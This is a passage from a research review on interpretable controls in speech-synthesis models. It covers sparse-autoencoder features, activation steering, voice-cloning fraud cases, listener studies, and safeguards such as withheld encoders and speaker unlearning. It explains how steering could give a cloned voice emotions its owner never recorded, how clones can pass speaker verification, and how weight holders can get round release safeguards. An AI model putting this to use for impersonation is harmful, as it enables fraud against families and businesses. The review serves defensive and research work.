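| SAE | 43% | 63% | 92 |
| Random | 25% | 60% | 17 |
| Principal component | 8% | 50% | 1 |
| Guessing | 9% | 50% | – |

Random directions nearly match the SAE on the label test alone, so passing that test is weak evidence for a feature. The other two tests distinguish the SAE from random directions much better. These results favour SAEs more than those Korznikov and colleagues found in language models, although the random baselines differ.

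After testing the remaining features that had enough example clips, the team had validated 684 of 3,583 features. It also asked people to judge 50 features that had passed and 50 that hadn't. They were 64.4% accurate with the validated labels and 51.0% with the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Validation selects better labels, but a person who reads one still can't tell very reliably which clips it describes.

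Most validated features correspond to types of speaker. Of the first 92, 72 combined a timbre with an accent or a way of talking, such as male audiobook narration or breathy female storytelling. The rest included laughter, whispering, vocal fry and recording conditions, and the full set also included preaching, throat clearing and background music. Diwan and colleagues suggest that speaker types may dominate because a voice-cloning model needs to devote much of its capacity to timbre, or because timbre is easier for Gemini to detect and describe. Features whose clips came from at most five groups of similar voices made up 19.5% of those tested but 63.7% of those that passed validation.

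The tests establish that a label fits the clips that activate a feature. They don't involve changing the feature and listening to the result, so they leave open whether any of the 684 features can be used to control a voice.

### Three strong controls in CosyVoice3

The CosyVoice3 study did change some features. It computes the feature scores z, shifts the chosen ones, and converts the result back into an activation:

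z′ = z + α · s · Z̄

h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec

Z̄ is the usual scale of each feature's scores, s is +1 or −1 for a chosen feature and zero for all others, and α sets the strength. The study tested three features at layer 20 on 40 voices, each reading ten texts.

| Feature | Measurement | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughter | Probability of laughter | 0.015 | 0.791 (α = 60) |
| Speaker gender | Probability of a male voice | 0.629 | 0.944 (α = −50), 0.063 (α = 50) |
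| Speech rate | Duration of voiced speech | 3.96 s | 10.57 s (α = −50), 2.75 s (α = 50) |

These single features had large effects. The gender feature shifted the voice in both directions for male and female reference speakers, and the rate feature stretched speech to nearly three times its usual length. According to the study, the words remained intact.

But the study chose candidates partly by generating steered samples and measuring the results. Although this is a sensible way to find good controls, three features selected this way can't show how many of the other 16,381 would work. The steering measurements also cover only the intended property, so they don't show whether a speaker made to talk slowly still sounds like the same person.

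The second formula has the same flaw as *StyleTTS2 Studio*, since it drops whatever the features don't capture. At layer 20, the features explain about 82% of the variance, so the model loses some information before anyone moves a control.

### Six features for an emotion

Du and colleagues found features for emotion in IndexTTS2. They generated the same sentences in the same voices with neutral and emotional references, and gave each feature the score

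Δ = (share of emotional sentences in which it activates) − (share of neutral sentences in which it activates)

For anger, the six best features all scored 1, meaning they activated in every angry sentence and in no neutral one. The team steered by raising six such features together, and compared this with steering along a mean-difference direction and with raising six random SAE features.

Twenty listeners rated how well the speech expressed the intended emotion. The selected features scored 3.22 out of 5, the mean difference 3.10 and the random features 1.82. Choosing the right features matters, but their advantage over the mean difference is small. The automatic emotion score differed much less between the three methods. For anger, they scored 0.912, 0.910 and 0.892 respectively, so random features might seem to work almost as well if judged by that score alone.

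The features had a clearer advantage at high strength, where their word error rate was 0.57%, compared with 2.86% for the mean difference. However, they mixed acoustic properties. One emotion feature raised the average pitch by 23 hertz and made the speech louder, though it left the duration about the same. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. When Du and colleagues enlarged it from 4,096 to 10,240 features, the emotions split across more of them and became harder to interpret.

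### Testing fifty-five properties in six models

Diwan and colleagues tested how well this kind of control works across many properties in Qwen3-TTS, CosyVoice2, two Fish models and two Higgs models. They used automatic tools to measure 55 concepts, mostly the high and low ends of properties such as pitch, energy, noise and pause length, along with scores for gender, emotion and accent. People had labelled another 21 concepts, including "whispered", "nasal" and "British".

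The team first trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from the features. It measured them with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and corrected for what a classifier gets by always answering yes:

normalised F1 = (F1 − F1_yes) / (1 − F1_yes)

If half the clips are high-pitched, labelling every clip high-pitched gives an F1 of 0.67. A classifier with an F1 of 0.9 then has a normalised score of 0.7.

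Two sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were enough to predict pitch, energy and gender well in Qwen3-TTS, but accent and speaking rate needed many more. In all six models, principal components and random directions predicted the measured concepts better than SAE features did when the classifiers could use every feature. SAE features predicted the human-labelled concepts better than principal components did when the classifiers could use only two features.

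Random directions work well for classification because 4,096 of them together preserve everything in an activation of 1,024 numbers, and a classifier that receives them all can recombine them to extract the information relevant to its task. But each direction alone is a mixture of everything, so pushing the activation along one or two of them is unlikely to have a specific effect.

That is what happened when the team steered. For each measured concept, it took the two most predictive features and added

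λ(σ₁s₁d₁ + σ₂s₂d₂)

where d is a feature's direction, σ the typical spread of its scores and s its sign. The main tests used λ = 1. A steady push made the pitch of Qwen3-TTS climb as the sentence went on, so the team faded the push to zero over the expected length of the speech. It then divided each change by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles in real recordings. If that range were 90 to 250 hertz for pitch, a rise of 40 hertz would count as 0.25.

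Random directions had almost no effect. SAE features worked well for pitch, energy, added noise and several aspects of voice quality, but most changes in accent and emotion were small. Principal components were competitive with SAE features. The average effect was larger in Qwen3-TTS and the Fish models than in CosyVoice2 and Higgs TTS 2, where SAE features barely changed the pitch, although principal components and mean differences could change it. In Higgs TTS 3, SAE steering severely damaged the speech. That SAE's training had deteriorated partway through and the team used an earlier checkpoint, so the damage may come from the SAE rather than the model.

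Researchers have had a similar debate about whether SAEs are worth using in language models. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that SAEs steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, when labelled data guided the choice of features.

The choice of features may also explain why emotion hardly changed in Diwan and colleagues' test. They picked two features by the difference in average score, whereas Du and colleagues picked six by how often each activated. When Du and colleagues instead selected features by the size of their scores, similarity to angry speech fell from 0.912 to 0.822. They also found that happiness responded to a single feature, but anger and sadness benefited from more. Yang and Hansen strongly changed accent in Qwen3-TTS with a mean-difference direction at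 layer 15, so the weak result at layer 19 doesn't mean that the model's accent can't be controlled.

### Why reading a property isn't controlling it

In Vigneaux and Cole's experiments, a classifier that could recognise an intonation pattern gave a poor direction for producing it. Diwan and colleagues checked whether prediction is a better guide to SAE features. For each of the 55 concepts, they compared how well two features predicted the concept with how far those features moved it. The rank correlation across concepts was 0.20 at layer 19 of Qwen3-TTS and 0.22 at layer 26. In the two Fish models it was −0.07 and 0.00, so better prediction did not go with a larger effect.

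Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b, that both rise with pitch. Later layers use only a to generate the sound. A classifier can predict pitch from either number, but increasing b doesn't change the sound.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found this pattern in a language model that answered "True" or "False". Removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

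In Qwen3-TTS, two SAE features at layer 19 predict clip duration well, yet steering them barely changes it. The study summarised each clip by taking every feature's highest score over all tokens, which may partly explain this result. A longer clip gives a feature more chances to reach a high score, so the scores could track duration even if the model never uses the features to set its timing.

How well steering works also depends on the layer. In *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026) made faster and slower copies of 500 recordings without changing their pitch, and used them to compute a speed direction at each layer of Qwen3-TTS, MOSS-TTS and CosyVoice2. Classifiers could tell slow speech from fast almost perfectly at nearly every layer, but steering hardly changed the speed in the early layers, worked best around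 the middle and weakened again towards the end. The best layer in Qwen3-TTS was 14, so layer 19 may be past the point where speed responds well. Finding the right layer requires steering at several and measuring the speech.

Verdini and colleagues also found a better remedy for pushes that build up over a sentence. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they set the activation's position along the speed direction:

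h′ = h + (target − s(h)) · v

Here s(h) is the current position and v is the direction, scaled to length one. If the target is 2 and the current position is 0.5, the method adds 1.5. If the current position is 2.6, it subtracts 0.6. Under strong steering toward slow speech, adding a fixed amount made 92% of Qwen3-TTS outputs run on without end. With the position set instead, no outputs ran on, and speech slowed from 3.54 to 2.14 words per second with a word error rate of 8.6%. Speaker similarity still fell from 0.71 to 0.52, so the voice changed along with the speed. Setting the position can also cause more errors than adding a fixed amount. On a public test set, moderate steering toward faster speech raised CosyVoice2's word error rate from 2.4% to 17.6% when the position was set, compared with 4.2% when a fixed amount was added.

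### How separate the controls are

Diwan and colleagues also measured the side effects of steering each concept. They listed the properties a user would want to keep, took the typical size of the change in each, and reported the median across the list. In Qwen3-TTS and the Fish models, mean-difference directions had the smallest side effects, followed by SAE features and then principal components. Stronger steering increased the side effects of all three. SAE features reduced intelligibility and predicted sound quality less than principal components did, but mean differences preserved predicted quality best.

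At least for properties that can already be measured, the difference between the averages of two groups of recordings gave more separate control than SAE features did, contrary to the hope that SAE features would be purer. This method also needs no dictionary. SAE features remain more useful for finding properties that nobody has labelled.

Even the best ranking here doesn't guarantee a control that changes only the target property. The list of protected properties excludes any that have a correlation of 0.35 or more with the target in real speech. This is fair, since a louder voice really does differ in other ways, but it almost certainly means that a pitch control isn't penalized for making a woman sound like a man, which is the side effect that a user would mind most. A median can hide severe damage to a minority of properties, so the paper also reports the 90th percentile. It doesn't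 measure speaker similarity, so the results don't show whether a speaker would still sound like the same person after her pitch was raised this way.

The CosyVoice3 study concludes that SAE features can serve as practical controls, while Diwan and colleagues conclude that they work only for some properties and some models. These conclusions are compatible, since the CosyVoice3 study presents three successes and Diwan and colleagues report an average over 55 attempts. The two studies also changed the features by different amounts. The CosyVoice3 study moved them by 50 or 60 times their usual scale for the whole utterance, whereas Diwan and colleagues moved them by one standard deviation and faded the change out. The gap may be smaller than it looks if the "usual scale" is an average that includes the many moments when a feature is inactive, but the CosyVoice3 change was probably still much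 larger.

Gender shows why steering strength could matter. In Qwen3-TTS, two features predict gender well, but it ranks in the lower half of the 55 concepts for steering. A gender classifier gives most voices a probability near zero or one, so moderate steering can alter the voice without changing the score much. Strong steering, as in CosyVoice3, moves the voice across the classifier's boundary. Testing both strengths on the same model, with the same measure of side effects, would show how much of the disagreement is real.

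### Features in audio codecs

SAEs also work on codecs alone, without any text or language model. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues encoded recordings with five codecs, including Qwen3-TTS's own, changed selected features and decoded the result. In an earlier case study on accent (March 2026), the same team found that classifiers could detect accents from such features, but hadn't yet tried to change the sound.

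The September study compared two groups at a time, such as women and men, and found the 30 features most frequent in each group relative to the other. To make a woman's voice sound male, it set the "male" features to +α and the "female" ones to −α, but only where they were already active. The edit can therefore strengthen or reverse a feature in a given frame, but it can't add one that is missing.

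Gender responded most consistently. In every codec, women's voices could be shifted until a classifier scored them as almost certainly male. The reverse worked nearly as well in three codecs and less well in the other two, EnCodec and DAC. Making older speakers sound younger was easier than making younger speakers sound older. SpeechTokenizer, the best codec for ageing a voice, brought young adults to a predicted age of 52, while EnCodec never made them sound older. Shifts between American and British accents worked in both directions, though a higher α did not always strengthen the effect. South Asian accents could be made more American, but shifting American speech towards a South Asian accent had little success.

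Editing thirty random features in one codec, Mimi, produced smaller shifts than editing the selected features, which supports the selection method. The researchers made this selection using the same labelled recordings they then edited, so the effects might be weaker on new speakers. The edits generally raised the word error rate and lowered predicted quality, and larger identity changes often came with the most damage.

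## Voice cloning and its misuse

Most of the open models described so far can copy a voice as released, from a few seconds of reference audio, without a slider, steering direction or sparse autoencoder. Latent control adds the ability to make a cloned voice express something its owner never recorded, and to produce voices that belong to no real person.

### What latent control adds to a clone

Suppose a fraudster has only Ruth's cheerful voicemail greeting and wants to fake a sobbing call from her to her mother. A plain clone tends to reproduce the mood of the recording it is made from, so it would sound cheerful.

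One way to give a cloned voice the right emotion is to use a reference clip that already has it, as Mistral's testers did. *Voxtral TTS* compares their results with those of v3, a commercial model from ElevenLabs that accepts emotion tags in the text. Listeners preferred Voxtral TTS in 51% of the comparisons that had a winner, so the right clip worked about as well as the tags. Somebody who impersonates a president gains little from latent control because hours of speech in many moods are available, but it could help much more when the target is a private person and the only recording is a single calm clip.

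*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* lists ten versions of the model, five of which can clone a voice. Only one of those five also follows written instructions about style. Anyone who has a model's weights can also use activation steering to control a cloned voice's style. Clark and colleagues steer ZONOS3-Mini along six axes (valence, arousal, dominance, loudness, tempo and clarity), which they computed from average differences between speaking styles. The steering can apply to a whole utterance or a single word. They calibrated it separately for each voice, and their three default voices passed automatic checks for most of the twelve axis endpoints. It is less clear how well steering works on an arbitrary cloned voice.

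A change of emotion can leave the speaker's identity intact. When Wang, Tan and colleagues steered CosyVoice 2's language model towards an emotion, the speaker similarity score hardly changed. But a neural network produced that score, and none of the steering studies asked people who knew the speaker whether they recognised the voice.

Blended and sampled voices are a poor way to impersonate Ruth, but a scammer can use them to pose as a bank employee, a recruiter or a lawyer whom the victim has never met. ZONOS3-Mini has latent directions for age, gender presentation and vocal texture, which users can combine to build such characters. Accent is harder to control. Clark and colleagues trained a small adapter for each of 14 accents. On average, a classifier detected the target accent in 39% of clips, up from 13%, while word error rate rose from 3.7% to 14.3%.

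A fraudster who needs an unfamiliar voice can clone a stranger's voice from the internet, so inventing one offers only a limited advantage. The main difference is that an invented voice usually has no owner who could recognise it and complain, which matters for laws that depend on consent.

### How closely current models copy a voice

The usual test of voice cloning is Seed-TTS-Eval. According to *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026), the model receives about three seconds of speech from an unfamiliar speaker and reads a new sentence in that voice. The output is scored for word errors and similarity to the speaker. Wang and colleagues write in their report on Confucius4-TTS that the English part has 1,088 samples from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The table shows English results from *FireRedTTS3* (2026), with similarity multiplied by 100.

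| Model | Word error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 2.00% | 67.0 |
| IndexTTS2 | 2.23% | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.23% | 71.7 |
| CosyVoice 3 (larger version) | 2.22% | 72.0 |
| Seed-TTS (ByteDance, not released) | 2.25% | 76.2 |
| dots.tts | 1.80% | 77.0 |

F5-TTS dates from 2024 and dots.tts from June 2026, so the top score is now well above what a good open model reached two years ago. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) reports a score of 77.2 for FireRedTTS3, although dots.tts still had the highest average when the Chinese tests were included.

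It is hard to tell from these differences how alike two voices sound. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that two verification networks often ranked the same systems differently. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, cites tests by the security firm McAfee for the claim that three seconds of speech are enough for an 85% match. This claim calls for the same caution, because without knowing how the match was measured, nobody can tell from the number how many people the clone would fool.

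Clear speech and close imitation can also conflict. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) found that Qwen3-TTS and IndexTTS2 made very few word errors but produced clean, studio-like voices that sounded less like the real speakers. The paper's own model copied the speakers' acoustic quirks more faithfully but made more word errors. The model's developers had an interest in the result of this comparison, but the trade-off is plausible.

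For other languages, the Qwen team used a test from MiniMax. The larger 12-hertz version of Qwen3-TTS scored between 0.71 (French) and 0.82 (Italian and Portuguese) for similarity, and beat MiniMax's and ElevenLabs' commercial systems in all ten languages. Wang and colleagues note that this test has only two reference speakers per language, so the ranking is based on twenty voices.

Mistral also had native speakers compare clones of two well-known people in each of nine languages. They preferred Voxtral TTS to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of cases, ranging from 49.4% for Dutch to 87.8% for Spanish. The listeners judged likeness together with naturalness and expressiveness, so it is impossible to tell how much of the preference concerned identity. Mistral also found that ElevenLabs v3 did better with listeners than Flash.

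By November 2026, small open models scored nearly as well as commercial ones on automatic measures. Clark and colleagues measured similarity on clean speech in four languages and reported 83.1 for ZONOS3-Mini, 82.9 for ElevenLabs v4 and 85.0 for Cartesia Sonic 3.6. The comparison slightly favors ZONOS3-Mini because the team had used the same similarity network to choose and reward outputs in the last stages of its training. Those stages raised its similarity by 1.4 points across all languages.

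The full results also qualify the earlier finding that clones can outscore genuine recordings. On clean read speech in 35 languages, genuine second recordings averaged 70.7 and the best system's clones averaged 87.6. On everyday recordings in 20 languages, the genuine ones averaged 79.3 and the best system's clones 77.8. Social media clips are more like the everyday recordings, so clones made from them are probably less exact than the scores for clean read speech suggest.

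ZONOS3-Mini can also run on a Pixel 9 phone, where it produces speech in real time and starts within 0.8 seconds. The smallest version that met the team's quality thresholds takes up 0.66 gigabytes. A caller could therefore hold a live conversation in a cloned voice without sending anything to a company that might refuse the request or keep a record of it.

### Whether listeners can tell

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 US residents with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, using two recorded responses from each. In one experiment, 304 people heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person spoke in both, without being told that some voices were synthetic.

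The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs of genuine clips from one person, 83% of pairs combining a genuine clip with a clone of that person, and 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices. The low rate for similar voices shows that listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything. The clones were good but imperfect, as 27% of listeners accepted every clone as the same person, while 59% accepted every genuine pair.

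Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with 50% for guessing. Barrington and colleagues point out that earlier studies, which used less advanced synthesis, found accuracies of 70% to 80%.

In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was higher for unscripted clips (77%) than for scripted ones (57%), though the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. Barrington and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. This advice seems sensible, but it may stop working as models get better at spontaneous speech.

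In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested both cloned and invented voices. They cloned the voices of 40 people from about four minutes of speech each, and matched the clones with 40 voices that ElevenLabs' Voice Design tool sampled from its latent space. In each of three experiments, 50 British residents labelled single sentences as human or AI-generated. The table shows how often they chose "human".

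| Voices in the experiment | Real people | Clones | Sampled voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and sampled | 81% | – | 41% |
| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | – |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

In experiments from October 2024, cloned voices passed as human almost as often as real people's voices did. Sampled voices, which don't copy a real person, passed much less often. The results may differ with newer tools.

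The recordings of real people were the same in every experiment, but listeners called 81% of them human when the fakes were poor and 62% when the fakes were good. Convincing clones may therefore also do harm by leading people to dismiss genuine recordings or calls for help.

Before learning that any voice was synthetic, listeners also rated the voices for trustworthiness and dominance on scales from 0 to 100. Sampled voices scored slightly higher than real ones for trustworthiness (57.9 against 53.8) and much higher for dominance (58.1 against 40.4). A voice can apparently sound authoritative without sounding entirely human, so someone impersonating an official might succeed with such a voice.

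Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings, including the human ones, and regenerated synthetic clips that had obvious faults. A careful forger could do the same with a prepared message, but not during a live call. The clean-up also took away some of what makes a real recording sound human, which may have narrowed the gap. But the models have improved since both studies, so current clones probably fool people more often.

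The listeners in both studies didn't know the speakers. Ruth's mother has heard Ruth's voice for decades, which should help her. But a frightened parent can't give the voice the full attention that study participants can.

*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that a short training session changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make the listeners any better at identifying it.

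### Voice authentication

Some banks and other services check a caller's identity by comparing their speech with an enrolled recording. They use the same kind of network that computes speaker similarity, so the scores above are directly relevant. On clean speech, the best clones were on average closer to the reference than a second recording of the real person. A threshold loose enough to admit most genuine customers would therefore also admit many of these clones. On everyday recordings, the two averages were close together, so the risk is not much lower.

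Blending voices raises a separate problem. A verification system often accepted Krishnamurthy and Rattani's blended voices as matches for both of the speakers they combined, so a service that relied on such a system alone couldn't be sure that an enrolled voice belonged to only one person.

These results come from laboratory tests of verification networks without other defences. A deployed service can add a detector for synthetic speech or ask for another proof of identity, and telephone lines distort the sound, so the figures aren't success rates against any real bank. But they mean a close match between two voices is now weak evidence that the same person is speaking.

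### Fraud on record

In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with stealing about $129 million by using AI to impersonate chief executives and attorneys, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press report. According to the indictment, the scheme targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. An employee, often in accounting, got an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. In a phone or video call, AI mimicked the executive's voice and sometimes the face. A supposed attorney from a major law firm then told the employee where to wire the money. The alleged victims include hospital systems in Missouri and California and a bank in Rhode Island.

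These are allegations, and ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reported that the defendants were still awaiting extradition from Europe when the charges became public. Even if prosecutors prove all of them, the $129 million came from the whole scheme, including the forged emails and the fake lawyers, rather than from voice cloning alone. One defendant allegedly impersonated lawyers using a handwritten script. The employees had probably never heard the real attorneys speak, so any convincing voice would have worked. An employee might know the executive's voice, but ordinary cloning would be enough to imitate it, since many executives have given interviews or speeches that provide recordings to clone from.

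In a similar, earlier case in 2024, a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup paid out about $25.6 million after a video call with impostors posing as colleagues, including the chief financial officer. According to Arshad, the worker first suspected phishing, but the people on the call looked and sounded right. Because the call included video, it is impossible to say how much the voices contributed to the deception.

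Families lose smaller sums. In May 2026, a mother in Martinez, California, got a call from a man who claimed that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played a voice sobbing and apologising, and she was certain it was her daughter's. She wired $5,400 to Mexico over five hours, while her daughter was at work.

If the voice was a clone, control over emotion would matter most in this kind of crime, because few people post recordings of themselves in terror. But panic distorts a voice and the clip was short, so another person's sobbing might also have convinced her.

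National scam totals give little information about voice cloning in particular. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, an estimated 15 million American adults lost roughly $68 billion to scams in 2025, and 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake. That share is uncertain because victims may not notice AI, or may suspect it where there was none. AI scams also did not necessarily account for 12% of the losses, since some scams take far more money than others.

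The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related fraud in 2025, with losses of about $893 million, according to CaraComp's *AI Voice Cloning Fraud* (2026). CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, is a secondary source for these figures. They cover fraud involving any use of AI, including fake text and images, and leave out victims who never complained.

Reports of voice-cloning misuse seldom name the tool. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that prosecutors did not name one when they announced the $129 million case. An exception is a January 2024 robocall that reached an estimated tens of thousands of people. In it, a fake President Biden told Democratic voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the audio was paid $150 and used ElevenLabs, which offered instant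 cloning for as little as $5 a month.

The best-documented case involved a commercial service and plain cloning, and criminals had little need for anything else at the time. As late as March 2025, Consumer Reports found that four of six commercial products would clone a voice from public audio if the user ticked a box. Criminals may rely less on commercial services now that open models perform about as well, but the share of voice fraud that involves open models is unknown. The share that involves latent editing is even harder to establish, because a victim can't hear whether a cloned voice's sobbing came from a steering direction, an emotion tag or a recording of someone crying.

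## Safeguards built into models and releases

A company that runs a speech model on its own servers can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close a customer's account. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded the model, so the developer of an open model has to build any safeguards into the files before publishing them.

### Releasing a model without its encoder

In July 2025, Kyutai, a French research lab, published a text-to-speech model that takes its voice from a ten-second recording. The lab wanted people to clone voices only with consent, so it did not release the encoder that produces the voice embeddings. It provided hundreds of prepared voices instead, and volunteers can donate more.

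Withholding the encoder works because the synthesiser doesn't accept sound. In outline, it computes

speech = G(text, v)

where v is the voice in numerical form, and the encoder E supplies that voice:

v = E(recording)

Kyutai published its speech generator and a set of ready-made voice embeddings, but not the encoder that computes an embedding from a recording. Users can make the published voices say anything, but without the encoder they have no ordinary way to get an embedding of another person's voice. An embedding from a different speaker network doesn't help, because its numbers have different meanings.

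Mistral made the same choice with Voxtral TTS in March 2026. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *mistralai/Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, anyone who supplies a recording to the public version gets an error because the encoder's weights are missing. The model card, Mistral AI's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, lists 20 preset voices and refers people who want others to the company's own platform. Mistral therefore controls access to cloning and can refuse or monitor it, while users can run the rest of the model anywhere.

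Withholding a model's encoder makes cloning harder but doesn't prevent it, because outsiders have built substitutes for missing encoders. It also doesn't prevent activation steering, which needs only the model's weights.

Kyutai's next model, Pocket TTS, came out in January 2026 and can clone the voice in any recording when it runs on the user's own machine, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*, an overview of both releases. It has only 100 million parameters and runs about six times faster than real time on a laptop processor. The terms in the documentation, Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*, prohibit fraudulent calls and cloning without "explicit and lawful consent," and disclaim all liability for misuse. The lab's model list, Kyutai's *Text-To-Speech*, also includes a version without voice cloning for developers who don't need it.

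Terms of use may deter a business with a reputation to lose, but they can't stop a fraudster from running the model on a laptop. But F5-TTS, IndexTTS2 and other open models could already clone voices by then, so withholding one more encoder would probably have protected few people. Withholding an encoder is also easier to reverse than releasing it, because Kyutai can add cloning to a model later but can't recall an encoder that people have already downloaded.

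### Training a model to forget a speaker

Speaker unlearning tries to stop a model from cloning the voices of people who object, while leaving it able to clone others. The obvious method, deleting their recordings and retraining the model, hardly works because zero-shot models can imitate speakers who weren't in their training data. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* tested this method on VoiceBox, a model designed by Meta, by removing ten speakers' recordings. Speaker similarity between those recordings and the model's imitations fell only from 0.708 to 0.687.

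The paper's own method, teacher-guided unlearning, trains the model to ignore Ruth's recording. Let θ be the original model, θ⁻ the new one, x a reference recording and y a text. The goals are

θ⁻(x_Ruth, y) ≈ θ(y)

θ⁻(x_Daniel, y) ≈ θ(x_Daniel, y)

When the original model gets a text but no recording, it speaks in a random voice. That output, θ(y), becomes the training target whenever the new model gets Ruth's recording. For Daniel, who hasn't objected, training continues as usual on real speech. The total loss is

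L = λL_remain + (1 − λ)L_forget

with λ set to 0.2. The target voice has to be random because a fixed disguise would be easy to undo. If the model always lowered Ruth's pitch, for example, a user could raise it again afterwards.

| Method | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Word error rate, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
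| Trained again without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away from its old outputs | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

A similarity of 0.169 is within the usual range for two different people. The target matters because a model that learns only to avoid its old outputs can do so by producing noise, as the third row shows. In listening tests with 25 people, the forgotten speakers' similarity rating fell from 4.44 to 1.28 out of 5.

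Making a model unlearn one person's voice could also make it worse at imitating people who sound similar, such as a sister who may want to use the model. The paper tested this with recordings of other people whose similarity to a forgotten speaker was above 0.40. The model still imitated them almost as well after unlearning, scoring 0.622 compared with 0.637 before.

These results may not carry over to other models. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, rebuilt the method on F5-TTS. Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.510 for the forgotten speakers and from 0.678 to 0.549 for everyone else, so the model became worse at cloning voices in general. Training took 430 hours on two graphics processors. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they used the original code.

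Long lists of speakers to forget are also a problem. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) retrained the diffusion part of StyleTTS 2 so that a recording of a forgotten speaker would produce someone else's style vector. One version added a penalty for style vectors close to those of forgotten speakers. The table shows speaker similarity for the forgotten speakers, with the figure for everyone else in brackets.

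| Speakers to forget | Original model | Retrained | Retrained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 (0.87) | 0.77 (0.88) | 0.48 (0.87) |
| 15 | 0.88 (0.87) | 0.74 (0.87) | 0.71 (0.85) |
| 100 | 0.88 (0.87) | 0.81 (0.83) | 0.72 (0.78) |

These scores come from a different verification network, on which even strangers score high. When the researchers swapped the forgotten speaker's recording for another person's, the similarity was still about 0.63. Retraining therefore moved the voice about halfway from Ruth to a stranger when there were 1 or 15 people to forget, and less than a third of the way when there were 100. The score of 0.48 is lower than a stranger's, but the word error rate for that speaker rose from 2.7% to 7.9%, so part of the drop in similarity probably comes from damaged speech.

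Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that a long list of voices is hard to forget because the voices overlap in the latent space, so pushing the output away from one can push it towards another. They did not test the results with human listeners, and they leave for future work whether someone with the model's weights could restore a forgotten voice.

### Steering away from a speaker

Lee and colleagues' own method, TruS, changes no weights. It steers F5-TTS's activations away from a person while the model is speaking, and needs only one recording of that person. Like the mean-difference directions used for emotion, its direction comes from a subtraction. At each layer and each generation step, the method averages the activations for 30 other speakers to get a typical voice P, and compares this with the activation X for Ruth:

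S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

X′ = X − α(X · S)S

Xie and colleagues removed emotions with the same kind of subtraction. Suppose Ruth's vector X is (3, 4) and the typical speaker's vector P is (3, 1). They differ only in the second number, so S = (0, 1) and X · S = 4. With α = 1.2, the setting used in the experiments, X′ is (3, −0.8). The first number stays the same, while the second falls from 4 to −0.8, below the typical speaker's value of 1.

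TruS uses the cosine between X and P to choose where to steer. It skips the layers where Ruth is unusually close to the typical voice, and within the remaining layers it steers only at the steps where she differs more than average. Steering every layer lowered similarity slightly further for speakers from the training data (0.462 instead of 0.477) but raised their word error rate from 3.3% to 3.7%.

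Without steering, these speakers' similarity was 0.657. For people who weren't in the training data, steering lowered similarity from 0.668 to 0.488 and raised the word error rate from 2.0% to 3.3%. In a test with emotional recordings, the emotion hardly changed. But much of the resemblance to the speaker probably remains. Another unlearning method in the same comparison reduced similarity to 0.106, but it ruined the model's ability to clone anyone else.

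The steering runs only for people who have opted out, so other people's voices stay exactly the same, provided the system can tell who has opted out. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried a filter that replaced any recording whose similarity to a forgotten speaker's exceeded 0.86, the default threshold for their verification network. The filter also replaced so many other people's recordings that the similarity of the generated speech to their own voices fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the level expected for a stranger. An operator would need a much better way to recognise people who have opted out, and would have to keep a voice profile of each of them.

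TruS suits a company that runs the model for its customers. Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that people who have the weights can bypass safeguards of this kind by running the model without the steering code.

### Watermarks

An audio watermark is a faint signal that a program adds to speech so that a matching detector can later identify the clip. Recent systems train an embedder and a detector together. The embedder learns to change the waveform inaudibly, and the detector learns to find the change even after compression or added noise.

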